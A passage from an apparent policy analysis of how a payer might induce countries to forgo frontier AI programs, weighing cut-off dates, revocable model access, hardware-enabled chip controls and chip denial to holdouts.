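A payer could instead compensate only countries that had a frontier program before a certain date. This would remove the reward for starting one later and cost much less than paying every country. There might be good evidence of which countries qualify, since the few companies that make and sell the most advanced chips could report where the chips went.

The date would have to be in the past when the payer announced it, or governments would hurry to qualify. Gan describes a plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race and would pause in 2035. If compensation depended on a country's capacity in 2035, governments would have six years to expand that capacity.

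Even with a past cut-off date, payments would go to the countries that raced hardest and not to those that held back from the start, which many governments would find unfair. Belfield expects a similar complaint about any rule that allows some countries a dangerous capability and denies it to others. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's cut-off date left India permanently outside the treaty.

To enforce a cut-off date, the payer would also have to refuse to pay latecomers far more dangerous than the new refrigerant factories that the carbon market excluded. A new frontier AI program might threaten everyone, including the payer, so a government running one could reasonably expect the payer to waive the date. Falling costs make this more likely by bringing more countries within reach of the frontier each year. The payer would probably enforce the cut-off against small programs but not against the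 most threatening ones.

### Access that the payer can withdraw

Rewards that can be withdrawn make it less attractive for a state to take the payment and then resume building. They also discourage a third state that plans to collect once and keep its program in reserve. A company can cut off a country that uses its models over the internet, whereas North Korea could keep the fuel oil it had already received. Future chips might be revocable too, since Belfield describes chips that would slow down or stop working unless they regularly received a coded approval from outside.

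Recipients would see the same feature as a threat. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country might come to rely on foreign AI for its economy and public services, and the supplier could then demand almost anything by threatening to withdraw it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, see a related danger in chips with built-in controls. If one group of countries designed the licensing system, it might deliberately leave flaws that let it restrict another group's chips. They suggest that rival groups could each supply a control processor, so that neither had to trust the other's, but this would make the chips more expensive.

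Distrust also raises the price of restraint. Suppose model access is worth $1 billion a year to a country for ten years, or $10 billion in total. If the country expects a one in five chance each year after the first that the supplier will cut it off for good, the access is worth only about $4.5 billion. The payer would have to offer more than twice as much to achieve the same effect. Some onlookers who saw another country become dependent might also start their own AI programs, as insurance rather than to get paid.

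Access is worth still less if a country can easily get something similar elsewhere. Dennis and colleagues point out that AI may spread through ordinary trade and freely downloadable models even without a program to share it. As those models improve, a payer has to offer more for the loss of access to matter.

### Denying chips to holdouts

Denying countries advanced chips weakens the threat instead of reducing the reward, since a payer does not have to believe a threat to build from a country that cannot get them. Belfield argues that these chips are also hard to stockpile because new generations soon make them obsolete, so a country that left the agreement would gradually fall behind. Denial resembles the control of nuclear supplies that Gheorghe credits with slowing the spread of the bomb. It seems the strongest of the four remedies against new entry, but it does not address matching demands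 from countries inside the agreement.

Belfield acknowledges that the policy has several drawbacks. Countries cut off from chips have more reason to smuggle them, develop methods that need fewer of them and make their own. Belfield judged in 2024 that there was little smuggling and that self-sufficiency was years if not decades away, but governments cut off for a long time would have strong reason to keep trying. China would probably see the policy as hostile. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which buy many chips but had no effective regulation of frontier AI when Belfield wrote, could resent losing access. CNAS recommends that the United States continue to build secure data centers with both countries, under safeguards that keep them from overtaking the United States in computing power. A holdout elsewhere could cite those data centers when asking for its own.

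Denial also has to outlast a single government. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described an American rule that would have divided the world into close allies with almost no restrictions, embargoed countries such as China and Russia that could buy no advanced chips, and a large group in between. The rule was due to take effect in May 2025, but the Trump administration signaled before then that it would repeal and replace it. If restrictions can change this quickly, a holdout may do better by waiting than by negotiating.

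The policy can also create new claims for payment. Dennis and colleagues describe how a leading country could restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to lift the restrictions in return for concessions. The other country would be making concessions to get chips it could once have simply bought, so it might reasonably ask for more.
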